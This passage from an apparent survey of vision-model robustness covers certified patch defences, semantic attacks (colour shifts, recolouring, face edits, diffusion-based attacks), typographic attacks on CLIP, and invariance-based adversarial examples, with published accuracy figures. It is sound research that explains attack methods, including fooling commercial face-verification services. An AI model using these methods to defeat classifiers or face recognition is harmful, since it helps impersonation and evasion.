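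- If no such mask exists, it looks for a pair of masks whose answer survives any two more. It may return that answer but does not certify it.

If the original picture keeps its label under every set of four masks, MRCert recovers and certifies the label after any single-patch attack. This condition is demanding because 36 mask positions give 58,905 sets of four different masks, and each set can hide twice as much of the picture as a pair.

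On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, MRCert reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked pictures. PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, certified none of them. The 35.1% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is for unaltered pictures and a patch with four times the area. MRCert's proof assumes that the classifier labels the original picture correctly, so if the classifier mistakes a dog in that picture for a wolf, MRCert can certify "wolf".

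Lu and colleagues adapted the two-mask test for robots controlled by camera images. Their method, CertVLA, checks whether the movements produced under different masks agree within a tolerance, which they set using runs without an attack. Requiring exact agreement would reject almost everything, because a robot's movements are continuous and every mask changes them slightly. A certified movement lies within the tolerance of one the model would have produced with the patch hidden, but this doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot completes its task. A larger tolerance makes the certificate easier to obtain but less informative.

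### Size, number and shape

Every certificate covers only the edits named in its assumptions.

| Method | Edits covered | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | Up to k pixels anywhere, with any colours | A small chance of error from sampling the votes |
| Exact few-pixel verification | Up to k pixels anywhere, with any colours | A network small enough to analyse |
| Band smoothing | One patch of limited width | A sufficient lead in votes |
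| PatchCleanser | One patch that fits inside a square of known size | Correct answers under every pair of masks |
| MRCert | As PatchCleanser, including a patch already present | At most one patch, and a correct answer for the original |

The masking proofs cover a patch with any content and any shape that fits inside the assumed square. Two altered pixels in opposite corners of the image fall outside these proofs because no single mask hides both, though randomized ablation covers them easily. Two small stickers at opposite ends of a road sign pose the same problem for masking.

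The size limit is also in pixels, not centimetres. A sticker 30 pixels wide in one camera frame is 60 pixels wide once the car is half as far away, so a proof for 32-pixel patches covers the sticker in the first frame but not in the later one.

Semantic edits don't fit these assumptions because people define them by meaning, and the same description can cover very different numbers of pixels. Repainting a car that fills a quarter of a 224-by-224 photograph changes about 12,500 pixels, and replacing the background may change more than half of the picture. But the largest patch in the standard ImageNet comparison covers 3%, or about 1,500 pixels. Enlarging the masks to hide the whole car would also hide the object the classifier is supposed to recognise.

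Some semantic edits, such as repainting a digit on a speed-limit sign, are small enough to fit within the area a patch certificate covers. The certificate then guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same, even if the edit has changed the correct label.

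## Semantic edits that should not change the answer

A semantic edit can change most of a photograph's pixels, so attackers who use such edits restrict the kind of change instead of its size.

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe the task as finding a picture x* that satisfies two conditions:

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x), \qquad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

F is the classifier and Ω is human vision, so an edit must change the classifier's answer while a person still sees the same object. Because no program can compute Ω, attackers choose a family of edits, such as colour changes, that they expect will leave the object recognisable to people, and search only within that family.

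Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, write the edited picture as G(x, a), where G is an editing program, x is the original picture and a is a short list of settings. One setting might control eyeglasses and another the apparent age of a face. An attacker who changes the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values to choose, but one who changes these settings may have only one to six. If G is a neural network, the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the settings by backpropagating through the classifier and G.

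### Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation by another, and leaves the value unchanged. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue amounts. A red pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) becomes green, (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), when its hue moves a third of the way round the wheel.

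The search makes up to 1,000 random tries. The first changes only the hue, and later ones allow increasingly large changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, this lowered VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The attacker could also obtain a particular wrong label 35.4% of the time, or about three of the nine wrong labels for a typical picture.

A single random change of hue fooled the network on just over 14% of pictures. This measures how often a colour change fools the classifier when nobody has chosen it for that purpose, which is closer to what happens when a camera has the wrong colour settings. The 5.7% comes from the search, which tests whether at least one harmful colour shift exists for each picture, and so matters more if someone is trying to fool the classifier.

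Training a network against faint changes to the whole picture gave almost no protection, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. This is unsurprising because turning the red pixel green changes two of its values by 0.6, about 19 times the usual limit of 8/255. Hosseini and Poovendran also trained VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted pictures, and it kept 69.1% accuracy under the search. They expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic edits.

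The attack relies on two assumptions, that shape matters more to people than colour and that keeping the value fixed preserves shape. The second is only roughly true. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same value, but yellow looks much brighter, so a hue shift can change the contrast between an object and its surroundings. Large saturation changes can also make a picture grey or garish.

### Recolouring and retexturing

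Instead of shifting all the colours together, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, used a neural network that adds plausible colours to grey photographs. The network accepts hints, which are small samples of colour at chosen places. The attack works as follows:

1. Remove the colour from the photograph but keep its lightness.
2. Group the original colours into eight clusters, and find the clusters where the colouring network is surest of the right colour. Roads are usually grey, for example, while an umbrella could be almost any colour.
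3. Take 50 hints from the four surest clusters, so that these areas start with their true colours.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants.

A second attack changes texture. It takes a photograph of the target class that already resembles the picture being attacked and transfers some of the photograph's texture to that picture, by matching how strongly different visual features occur together. With full access to three ImageNet networks, both attacks produced the chosen wrong label on 98% to 100% of pictures. The pictures came from ten clearly different classes, and the networks had classified all of them correctly before the attack.

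The colour changes form smooth patches, so they survive processing that removes fine noise. After JPEG compression, the four-cluster attack still succeeded on 42.6% of pictures, compared with 11.5% for an older pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner. Taking hints from only one cluster raised the success rate to 52.3%, but people found those pictures less realistic.

Bhattad and colleagues also altered the colouring network itself, without hints. The colours became unnatural, but they showed what the classifier had learned. A green tint made it more likely to choose "golf cart", presumably because golf carts usually appear on grass. When a grey road turned blue, the classifier labelled a plainly visible car "tench", a kind of fish.

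### Editing faces

Joshi and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female and was 99.7% accurate on ordinary test photographs. They edited 500 faces with two generative networks, Fader Networks and AttGAN, which can change an attribute of a face while trying to preserve the rest. For comparison, they tried ten random edits on each face and kept the most damaging. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after these edits, in per cent.

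| Attributes the attack could change | After a gradient search | After the worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses (Fader) | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Age (Fader) | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Nose shape (Fader) | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Eyeglasses, chubbiness and pale skin (Fader) | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| The same five and eyebrows (AttGAN) | 39.4 | 40.4 |

In the first four rows, the classifier withstands most random edits but fails on many edits found by the search. Its average accuracy on single random edits must be at least as high as the figures in the last column, where a face counts as a failure if any of its ten edits fools the classifier.

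In the fifth row, by contrast, ten random edits fooled the classifier far more often than the gradient search did, so the search must have missed many harmful settings. Gradient attacks on sparse edits can fail in the same way. The 70.4% is better evidence about the attack than about the classifier.

Attacks usually became stronger when they could change more attributes. Joshi and colleagues analysed this in a simplified case, where a linear classifier separates two round clouds of points and the attacker can move a point in k directions. They bound the error rate β by

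$$\beta \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(M - k\,c\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here M is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, σ is the spread of the cloud, ε limits the change to any one value, and c depends on the directions. Each extra direction reduces the bracketed term and so weakens the guarantee, which holds only while M is at least kcε. This agrees with the experiments, but it doesn't prove that real attacks must improve.

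The AttGAN attacks could also add a moustache. The original label still counted as correct in the experiment, although a moustache is a cue people use to judge whether a face is male.

### When the attribute does little of the work

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, in which a network turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. The attack tries to make a photograph of one person pass as another. It edits an attribute, such as hair colour, and then blends the original and edited versions.

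There are two ways to blend the original with the edit. The simpler way uses a single number to set the strength of the attribute, from no change to the full edit. The other mixes the editor's feature maps, with a separate proportion for every entry. Feature maps are the grids of internal values from which the editor builds the picture.

Against one verification network, adjusting the attribute alone succeeded for 0.08% of faces, about one of the study's 1,280, while blending the feature maps succeeded for all of them. Against three other networks, adjusting the attribute alone succeeded at most 0.31% of the time. The attack therefore works mainly because it can adjust many internal values, and the new hair colour contributes very little. A user who dyes their hair is unlikely to be mistaken for a particular stranger.

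The blended pictures fooled systems that the attackers had not used to make them. On the commercial service Face++, at a threshold where it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand, they succeeded 67.69% of the time, compared with 47.45% for a standard pixel attack applied to the edited faces. On a second service, AliYun, the blended pictures succeeded only 36.5% of the time.

### Diffusion editors

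Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an early example, DiffAttack. The attacker first runs the process backwards to find an internal code that reproduces the photograph. The attacker then uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to change this code, and the diffusion model turns the new code into a picture. An extra term in the loss preserves the diffusion model's self-attention, its record of which parts of the picture belong together, to keep the layout the same. Later attacks on face recognition use the same method to repaint part of a face or apply make-up.

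*ScoreAdv* (2025) alters the image during generation. After the diffusion model removes some noise at each step, the attack uses the classifier's gradient to nudge the result towards the wrong label. Both methods use what the model has learned about how photographs look, which helps them avoid visible noise.

These attacks share a limitation with feature-map blending. Many values in an internal code don't correspond to anything a person would name, so a successful attack may have hidden a pattern that fools the classifier in a natural-looking picture, without making any describable edit. Such an attack reveals a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would fail on a real car of another colour or a real face with make-up.

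### What people judged

All these attacks rely on people still seeing the original object. The older studies either didn't test this or tested something else.

| Study | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | No user study | The researchers themselves judged the objects recognisable |
| Bhattad and colleagues | 598 workers saw an attacked picture and its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one | They chose the recoloured picture 43% to 48% of the time and the retextured one 41% to 43% |
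| Qiu and colleagues | 77 participants judged whether attacked faces looked reasonable | They selected 39.1% of the edited faces and 30.3% of those from a pixel attack |

A score of 50% in the second study would mean that workers couldn't tell the attacked picture from the original. The recoloured pictures came fairly close to 50%, but how realistic a picture looks doesn't determine whether its label still applies. The car on the blue road is unrealistic but still obviously a car. An edited face can look natural and no longer resemble the same person, and Qiu and colleagues did not ask their participants about identity.

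A direct test would show people only the edited picture and ask them to choose from the classifier's list of labels. If people disagreed with the original label, the picture would not count as a classifier mistake. Without this test, the 5.7% and similar figures may include some pictures that people would also mislabel, though probably few on CIFAR-10, because colour defines none of its ten classes.

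Researchers have begun to study human judgement more systematically. *SCOOTER* (2025) is a framework for having people evaluate attacks with no pixel limit, and includes experiments on three diffusion-based attacks with 50 annotations each. The paper started from the expectation that these attacks would do better than colour-based ones because diffusion models can generate such realistic pictures.

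### Ordinary changes of colour, material, size and position

Diffusion editors can also make test pictures without searching for a model's weak points. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to test 13 segmentation models, which label each pixel rather than the whole picture. A language model rewrote each photograph's description, for example from "white horse" to "blue horse", and the editor changed the picture to match. A mask kept the edit inside the object, because editors often alter nearby details too.

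They also ran every photograph through the editor without asking for a change. On one dataset, Pascal, this lowered the intersection over union, averaged over classes and models, from 84.4 to 83.2 per cent, so the editing process itself did little harm. The table uses the same measure to compare the edited pictures with these reconstructions.

| Dataset | No edit | Colour | Weather | Style | Material |
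|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 83.2 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| COCO | 43.9 | 41.9 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 |

Changing an object's colour lowered performance by only two to three points, far less than the colour search lowered VGG16's. The tasks and models differ, and these colours, unlike those in the search, were not chosen for their effect on the model.

Material edits lowered scores by 23 points on Pascal but by under five on COCO. COCO also scores regions such as grass and sky, which the material edits did not change, and this may explain part of the difference. It is also less clear that the label should stay the same after a material edit, since a person might reasonably refuse to call a stone statue of a horse a horse.

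Shrinking an object or moving it within the scene lowered scores less. For three of the older networks tested on Pascal, either change lowered scores by between 2.0 and 4.6 points.

Yin and colleagues filtered the pictures by hand and kept the best ones. They also used a separate segmentation model to find likely editing errors, and excluded from the score any pixels where that model's loss was more than twice, or less than half, the usual value for the class. This protects the test from bad edits, but it may also remove good edits that are difficult for the models, so the true drops in performance could be larger.

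Automatic editing can still make test results misleading when an edit also changes other features. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), which uses edited pictures to study what influences a classifier, warns that such entangled edits can affect the scores. If an editor adds a fringe to a face and also smooths the skin, a drop in an age classifier's score may not be due to the fringe.

### Changing the background

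*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) measures how an image's background affects two classifiers. The first, OpenCLIP, turns images and captions into lists of numbers and chooses the caption whose list best matches the image's. The second, a diffusion classifier, uses an image generator. It adds noise to the image, has the generator predict that noise once for each candidate caption, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest error.

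The test used 20 ImageNet classes and kept the foreground object while changing what was behind it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| New, generated from the class name | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| New, generated from a caption of the picture | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
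| None | 81.3 | 97.1 |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points. Fathi and colleagues write that OpenCLIP lost about 2 points, but the accuracies in their table show losses of 5.5 and 7.4 points.

With a conflicting texture, the diffusion classifier's error rate rose from 8.6% to 27.6%, while OpenCLIP's rose from 2.5% to 9.9%. The diffusion classifier's increase was larger in percentage points (19.0 versus 7.4), but OpenCLIP's error rate grew by at least as large a factor (about 4 versus 3.2). OpenCLIP was still much more accurate.

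Removing the background gives clearer evidence that the diffusion classifier depends on it more than OpenCLIP does. The diffusion classifier's error rate more than doubled, to 18.7%, while OpenCLIP's hardly changed. Both classifiers did better with a background generated from the class name, perhaps because it gave each object a typical setting.

The diffusion classifier's scoring rule helps explain this. It adds up the errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Suppose an object fills 20 of every 100 pixels, and the correct caption gives an error 3 units lower than a wrong caption on each object pixel but 1 unit higher on each background pixel. The correct caption's total error is then 80 − 60 = 20 units higher per 100 pixels, so the classifier picks the wrong caption.

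A test of object size gave a similar result. The classifiers had to choose between a correct caption for a group of objects and one that misnamed a single object. The diffusion classifier was right 95.3% of the time when the misnamed object was the largest, but only 58.5% of the time when it was a smaller one, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 76.8%. The order of objects in the captions also differed between the two conditions, but the error maps suggest that size caused most of the diffusion classifier's difficulty.

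### An object that affects its neighbours

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other scenes. An object detector should detect the pasted object and keep its other boxes and labels, at least for objects that aren't covered. But the pasted object could affect detections elsewhere, and moving it slightly could change its own label and those of other objects. Causing these errors doesn't require searching for a harmful pattern, because the pasted object is an ordinary picture of something the detector has learned to recognise.

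These effects are possible because an object detector usually bases each box on information from a wide area around it. Context often helps, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat. But using it also means that an unexpected object can change the evidence for everything nearby.

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) found similar effects with a detector for seals on ice. Replacing a seal with generated ice removed all detections in 36 of 44 pictures, as expected if the detector relies on the seal itself. But in some pictures with several seals, removing one made the detector more confident about another, unchanged seal. The researchers also inserted boats, and the detector labelled half of the plausible ones as seals.

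An attacker can search for an edit that makes a model mislabel neighbouring objects. In one street scene, Qiu and colleagues inserted a car beside a pedestrian and adjusted the car's internal features until a segmentation model no longer marked the pedestrian.

### Written words

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions. Such models can classify an object by the words written on it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits this discovery to Goh and colleagues, who stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP gave the name on the label instead of the object's name. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It requires only a handwritten label, with no gradient or access to the model.

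The training explains much of the weakness. Captions often repeat words that appear in a photograph, such as the name on a shop front or a book cover, so a model matches more captions correctly if it can read. Nothing in this training teaches the model to distinguish a picture of an apple from a picture with the word "apple" in it.

CLIP's transformer summarises the picture in an extra token, the class token, which CLIP compares with the captions. Each layer has several attention heads that carry different information between tokens, and some heads in the later layers specialise in passing text in the picture to the class token. A small label can therefore outweigh the object it is stuck to, much as an adversarial patch can.

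*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of objects with misleading words, covering hundreds of object types. According to *Not What You Asked For*, the words lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models. A model's training data and design both affected how vulnerable it was. Large vision-language models, which connect an image model to a language model and can answer questions about pictures, also made mistakes, especially when their image model was vulnerable.

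Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, chose words by how closely CLIP matched them to the picture, and report a success rate 21% higher than with random words. An average over random words therefore understates what an attacker can do, just as random colour shifts do. An attacker can also make the words less suspicious, as in SceneTAP, another attack that *Not What You Asked For* describes, which uses a language model to plan text that suits the scene and decide where to put it.

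*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP by switching off the attention heads that pass text to the class token, leaving the rest of the model unchanged and without further training. This improved performance by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added text, and reduced accuracy on the ordinary version by less than 1%. The method was competitive with defences that retrain the model, and Hufe and colleagues also applied it to a medical model for diagnosing skin lesions. Horiba and colleagues mention a related approach that suppresses individual internal features of CLIP instead of whole heads.

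Few pictures in ImageNet-100 require reading, so the small drop in accuracy there doesn't show that models can do without it. A model without these heads may do worse when the words matter, as when it has to tell two medicine bottles apart. Hufe and colleagues aptly call such models "dyslexic".

Tests of such defences are also becoming more realistic. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) introduces a test set in which an image editor adds a wrong class name to each ImageNet-100 photograph. The name appears in one of seven styles and fits the scene. A defence that has only learned to ignore pasted-on captions would have more trouble with these pictures.

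A possible alternative to ignoring text is to connect the image model to a larger language model. Westerhoff and colleagues found that this made the whole system less vulnerable and improved its understanding of the written words. Such a system can recognise both the apple and the label on it, and use the question to decide which to name.

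## Small edits that should change the answer but do not

In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing 20 of a picture's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A classifier that still classifies the picture as a 3 is wrong, but an ordinary robustness test would count the unchanged answer as a success. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the edited picture an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same (is invariant) when it should change.

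With F for the classifier and Ω for human vision, as in the previous section, the edited picture x* has to satisfy

$$F(x^*) = F(x), \qquad \Omega(x^*) \neq \Omega(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The classifier must have labelled the original correctly, and people must still be able to assign one of the labels to the edited picture, so making the 3 unreadable doesn't count. Without the size limit ε, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the 3 with any 5 that the classifier already mistakes for a 3.

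### When a fixed budget forces a mistake

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) begins with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every picture the same label, which makes it resistant to every attack but useless. A classifier whose answer is constant only within a fixed distance of each picture can have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an edit within that distance may change the correct label.

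Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest edit that changes the correct label of x. If the classifier gives the same answer for all edits up to size ε, and ε is larger than ε*(x), then it gives the old label to a picture whose correct label has changed. No network design or training method can avoid this, because a classifier can't give the same answer for all these edits and also label every edited picture correctly.

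A smaller pixel budget removes the contradiction but protects against fewer harmless edits. Suppose changing 20 pixels turns a certain 3 into a 5, while adding 60 specks of dust around the edge leaves it an obvious 3. A classifier that labels the 3 correctly and keeps that label under every 25-pixel edit must get the 5 wrong. If the budget is cut to 19 pixels, the classifier can get the 5 right, but it may fail on the dusty 3. Any budget large enough to cover the dust also covers the edit that turns the 3 into a 5.

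A better distance measure would place the dusty 3 closer to the original than the 5. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned if it does this for all pictures, and they prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying perfectly. With an aligned measure, you could label every new picture correctly by storing one example of each digit and picking the nearest. The proof doesn't rule out measures that only improve on counting pixels, or budgets that vary from picture to picture. Varying the budget should help, since Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

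Sensitivity and invariance don't always trade off against each other, though. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a classifier that has to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one in 500 dimensions, but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point from the smaller sphere to the larger one by changing only those ten, and the classifier's answer stays the same. An attacker can also move a point along the larger sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the answer wrongly changes. Both failures happen because the classifier ignores those ten coordinates, and using all 500 would fix both.

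### Asking people to relabel digits

To test the argument, both papers edited MNIST digits and asked people what they saw. The few-pixel edits came from this procedure, shown here for an 8:

1. Take all training digits with other labels, and try small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. Choose the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, such as a 3.
2. Mark the pixels where the two digits differ by more than half the full brightness range, and group them into clusters.
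3. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. One cluster may contain the strokes that separate an 8 from a 3, while the others only thicken a curve.
4. Use a generative network to pick the combination that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

Choosing among the clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful edits changed a median of 25 pixels, about 3% of the picture. The procedure does not use the classifier being tested, so the same edited digits can test any model.

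Tramèr and colleagues report a study in which 40 people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. For 100 digits with few-pixel edits, the paper reports that at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 and on the original label for 34, with no consensus on 18. These numbers add up to 107, but the 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, so the 55 probably counts every digit whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% chose it. By either count, about half of the edits changed which digit people saw.

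The table compares models on the digits that people relabelled. Its middle column gives the usual robust accuracy, in per cent, under an attack that can change 25 pixels.

| Model | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0 | 80 |
| ABS (generative models of digits) | 43 | 58 |
| Binary-ABS | 63 | 47 |
| L0-Sparse (sparse Fourier transform) | 45 | 38 |
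| Trained against L∞ changes | 0 | 56 |
| Trained against L2 changes | 40 | 27 |

The undefended network agreed with people most often. The pattern is weaker among the defended models, since Binary-ABS has the highest robust accuracy but only middling agreement. The sample is small, so a single digit changes a score by almost two percentage points. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network, because the 2019 paper reported 54% for its baseline, slightly below ABS and the L∞-trained network, whose scores are the same in both papers.

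Better evidence comes from networks of the same design that Tramèr and colleagues trained with increasing limits on the L1 change, a substitute for a pixel budget. As the limit rose from 5 to 10 to 15, robust accuracy against 25-pixel attacks rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, while agreement with people on the relabelled digits fell.

In a parallel series of experiments with L∞ limits, even networks trained against changes below 0.1 per pixel did worse than an undefended network on edits of 0.3 and 0.4. The logical argument doesn't predict this, because those edits lie well outside the training limit and training didn't require the networks to ignore them. Small limits avoid the contradiction in principle, but training with them still made networks too invariant in these experiments.

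### A correct proof and a wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier certified to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, counting the original label as correct. On 100 automatically edited digits within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On 50 digits that one researcher had edited by hand, its labels matched people's on 12%.

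A program that repeated the original labels would have scored about the same, because people relabelled 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the answer won't change.

Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so few pictures with different labels lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task in which the correct label depends only on the sign of one number, which is +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign in the cleaned-up training data, though not in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on the test data and keeps its answer under any change of up to 0.99 per number. But moving the first number by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the correct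 label without changing the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the count of bright pixels may be a similarly misleading clue, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

Rotating and shifting the training digits before attacking them made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both at once instead of one after the other. It uses human labels because the earlier algorithm mislabelled some of the edited digits. The robustness result is compatible with the argument above, since training on relabelled digits no longer requires the same answer everywhere within the limit.

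### Photographs with the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist large changes. They expected the same conflict to appear on photographs once networks became more robust. They cited earlier work in which changes of 25/255 per pixel value reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. It classed 727 of them (28%) as invalid tests after a study with three people and GPT-4. The attack had added an object of another class in some images and made the labelled object impossible to see in others. Some of the errors that lower a classifier's robust accuracy are therefore reasonable answers, so 100% is probably the wrong target.

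Training against sparse edits may carry a similar risk. The method described earlier lets an attack change 120 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, enough to repaint a 10-by-12 rectangle, which could erase or add a small object.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies much larger changes that don't affect a model's label, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to these larger ones.

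### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

Models can be too invariant, missing changes that matter, even without robustness training. If CLIP, the image-and-caption model, represents two pictures with nearly the same list of numbers, any program that works from those lists will have difficulty distinguishing the pictures.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and a second collection for such "CLIP-blind pairs". A pair qualified if CLIP gave the two pictures a similarity above 0.95 (the maximum is 1) while DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions, gave them a similarity below 0.6. The researchers asked people and vision-language models questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit only if they answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, and all except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below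 the 25% expected from random guessing.

A model that can't distinguish which way the dog faces will probably give the same answer for both pictures and be wrong about one of them. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, the model can score below chance, even zero.

These pairs are separate photographs, so they may differ in many ways. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) compares each picture with a copy that has one deliberate edit, such as a red tin turned blue. An image generator made the 1,776 pairs, and one of the researchers checked each for unintended changes. On average, the two images in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels, compared with 97% in earlier tests.

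An encoder scores how similar each of two pictures is to each of two captions, "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". It passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders put the correct pairings on top. All 22 encoders in the study performed at or below chance, despite high scores on older tests.

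An encoder can respond to the edit and still fail. Suppose the original picture scores 0.310 for "red" and 0.290 for "blue", and the edited picture scores 0.305 and 0.295. Both scores moved in the right direction, but "red" still scores higher for the blue tin, so the encoder fails. A shift this small doesn't help an image search that has to choose the right caption.

### What vision-language models notice

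Vision-language models can answer questions about the difference between two pictures. *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with about 13,000 questions on nearly identical pairs, some edited and others taken from the same video. GPT-5-thinking was the best model tested. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with people's scores based on a tenth of the questions.

| Difference | Guessing | People | GPT-5-thinking |
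|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size or shape | 35.9 | 92.0 | 83.6 |
| Missing or added object | 23.2 | 97.0 | 85.4 |
| Number of objects | 48.9 | 97.0 | 79.9 |
| Position | 36.6 | 95.0 | 59.9 |
| Camera viewpoint | 42.1 | 98.0 | 68.5 |
| All ten types | 43.3 | 95.5 | 77.8 |

The gap is smallest for the kinds of difference that a local edit usually makes, and largest for position and viewpoint. Kim and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-4o, on simple drawn shapes, which let them vary the difficulty. The model almost always spotted a missing shape when there were four or fewer shapes, but did so less than 60% of the time when there were more than 32. It needed a brightness change of roughly 25% to score above 70%.

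Newer models do better, at least on multiple-choice questions. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) asked 11 models to choose the true difference between two pictures from four options, one of which was always "no difference". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.6%, and the weakest model, with about 7 billion parameters, scored 35.8%. On questions about added or missing objects, the best score was only 79.6%. Even that score is less impressive than it looks, because a strategy that used only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options scored 61.2% on those questions.

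Three small models wrongly chose "no difference" for 51% to 81% of the questions about noise, smoothing, brightness and overall colour. Most of those changes don't alter a picture's meaning, so missing them matters for image inspection but not for a program that names objects.

All these tests show the model both versions. A model that sees only the edited picture has a harder task, closer to the digit classifier's. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a part to familiar subjects, such as a third leg on a chicken or a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo, and asked five models to count. The models scored 100% on the unaltered subjects, but averaged 17.05% across all the altered pictures and puzzles and 1.01% on three-legged birds. About 76% of their answers were wrong but would have been right for the familiar version.

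Showing a model the original picture along with the altered one helps only modestly. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1% of counting questions correctly with the altered picture alone and 26.7% when it also saw the original. Across five subject areas, adding the original raised GPT-5's accuracy by an average of 7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 0.7.

### Captions, resolution and prior knowledge

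Training captions are a plausible reason CLIP misses some visual differences. CLIP can match a picture to the caption "a dog on a sofa" without recording which way the dog faces. DINOv2 separates the CLIP-blind pairs, which fits this explanation, but the researchers chose the pairs because DINOv2 separates them.

Experiments that change the training provide stronger evidence. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) added long captions and pairs of pictures from before and after an edit to the training data, and reports a substantial improvement on a version of the CLIP-blind test for encoders, where the original CLIP scored 18.5%. In *Same or Not?*, Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on 561,000 questions about whether two similar pictures show the same object, and the models became better at fine details, even in kinds of picture they had not trained on. Another approach trains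 the encoder to keep enough detail for a generative model to rebuild the picture. Both *un2CLIP* (2025) and *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) use it and report gains on that CLIP-blind test with several encoders.

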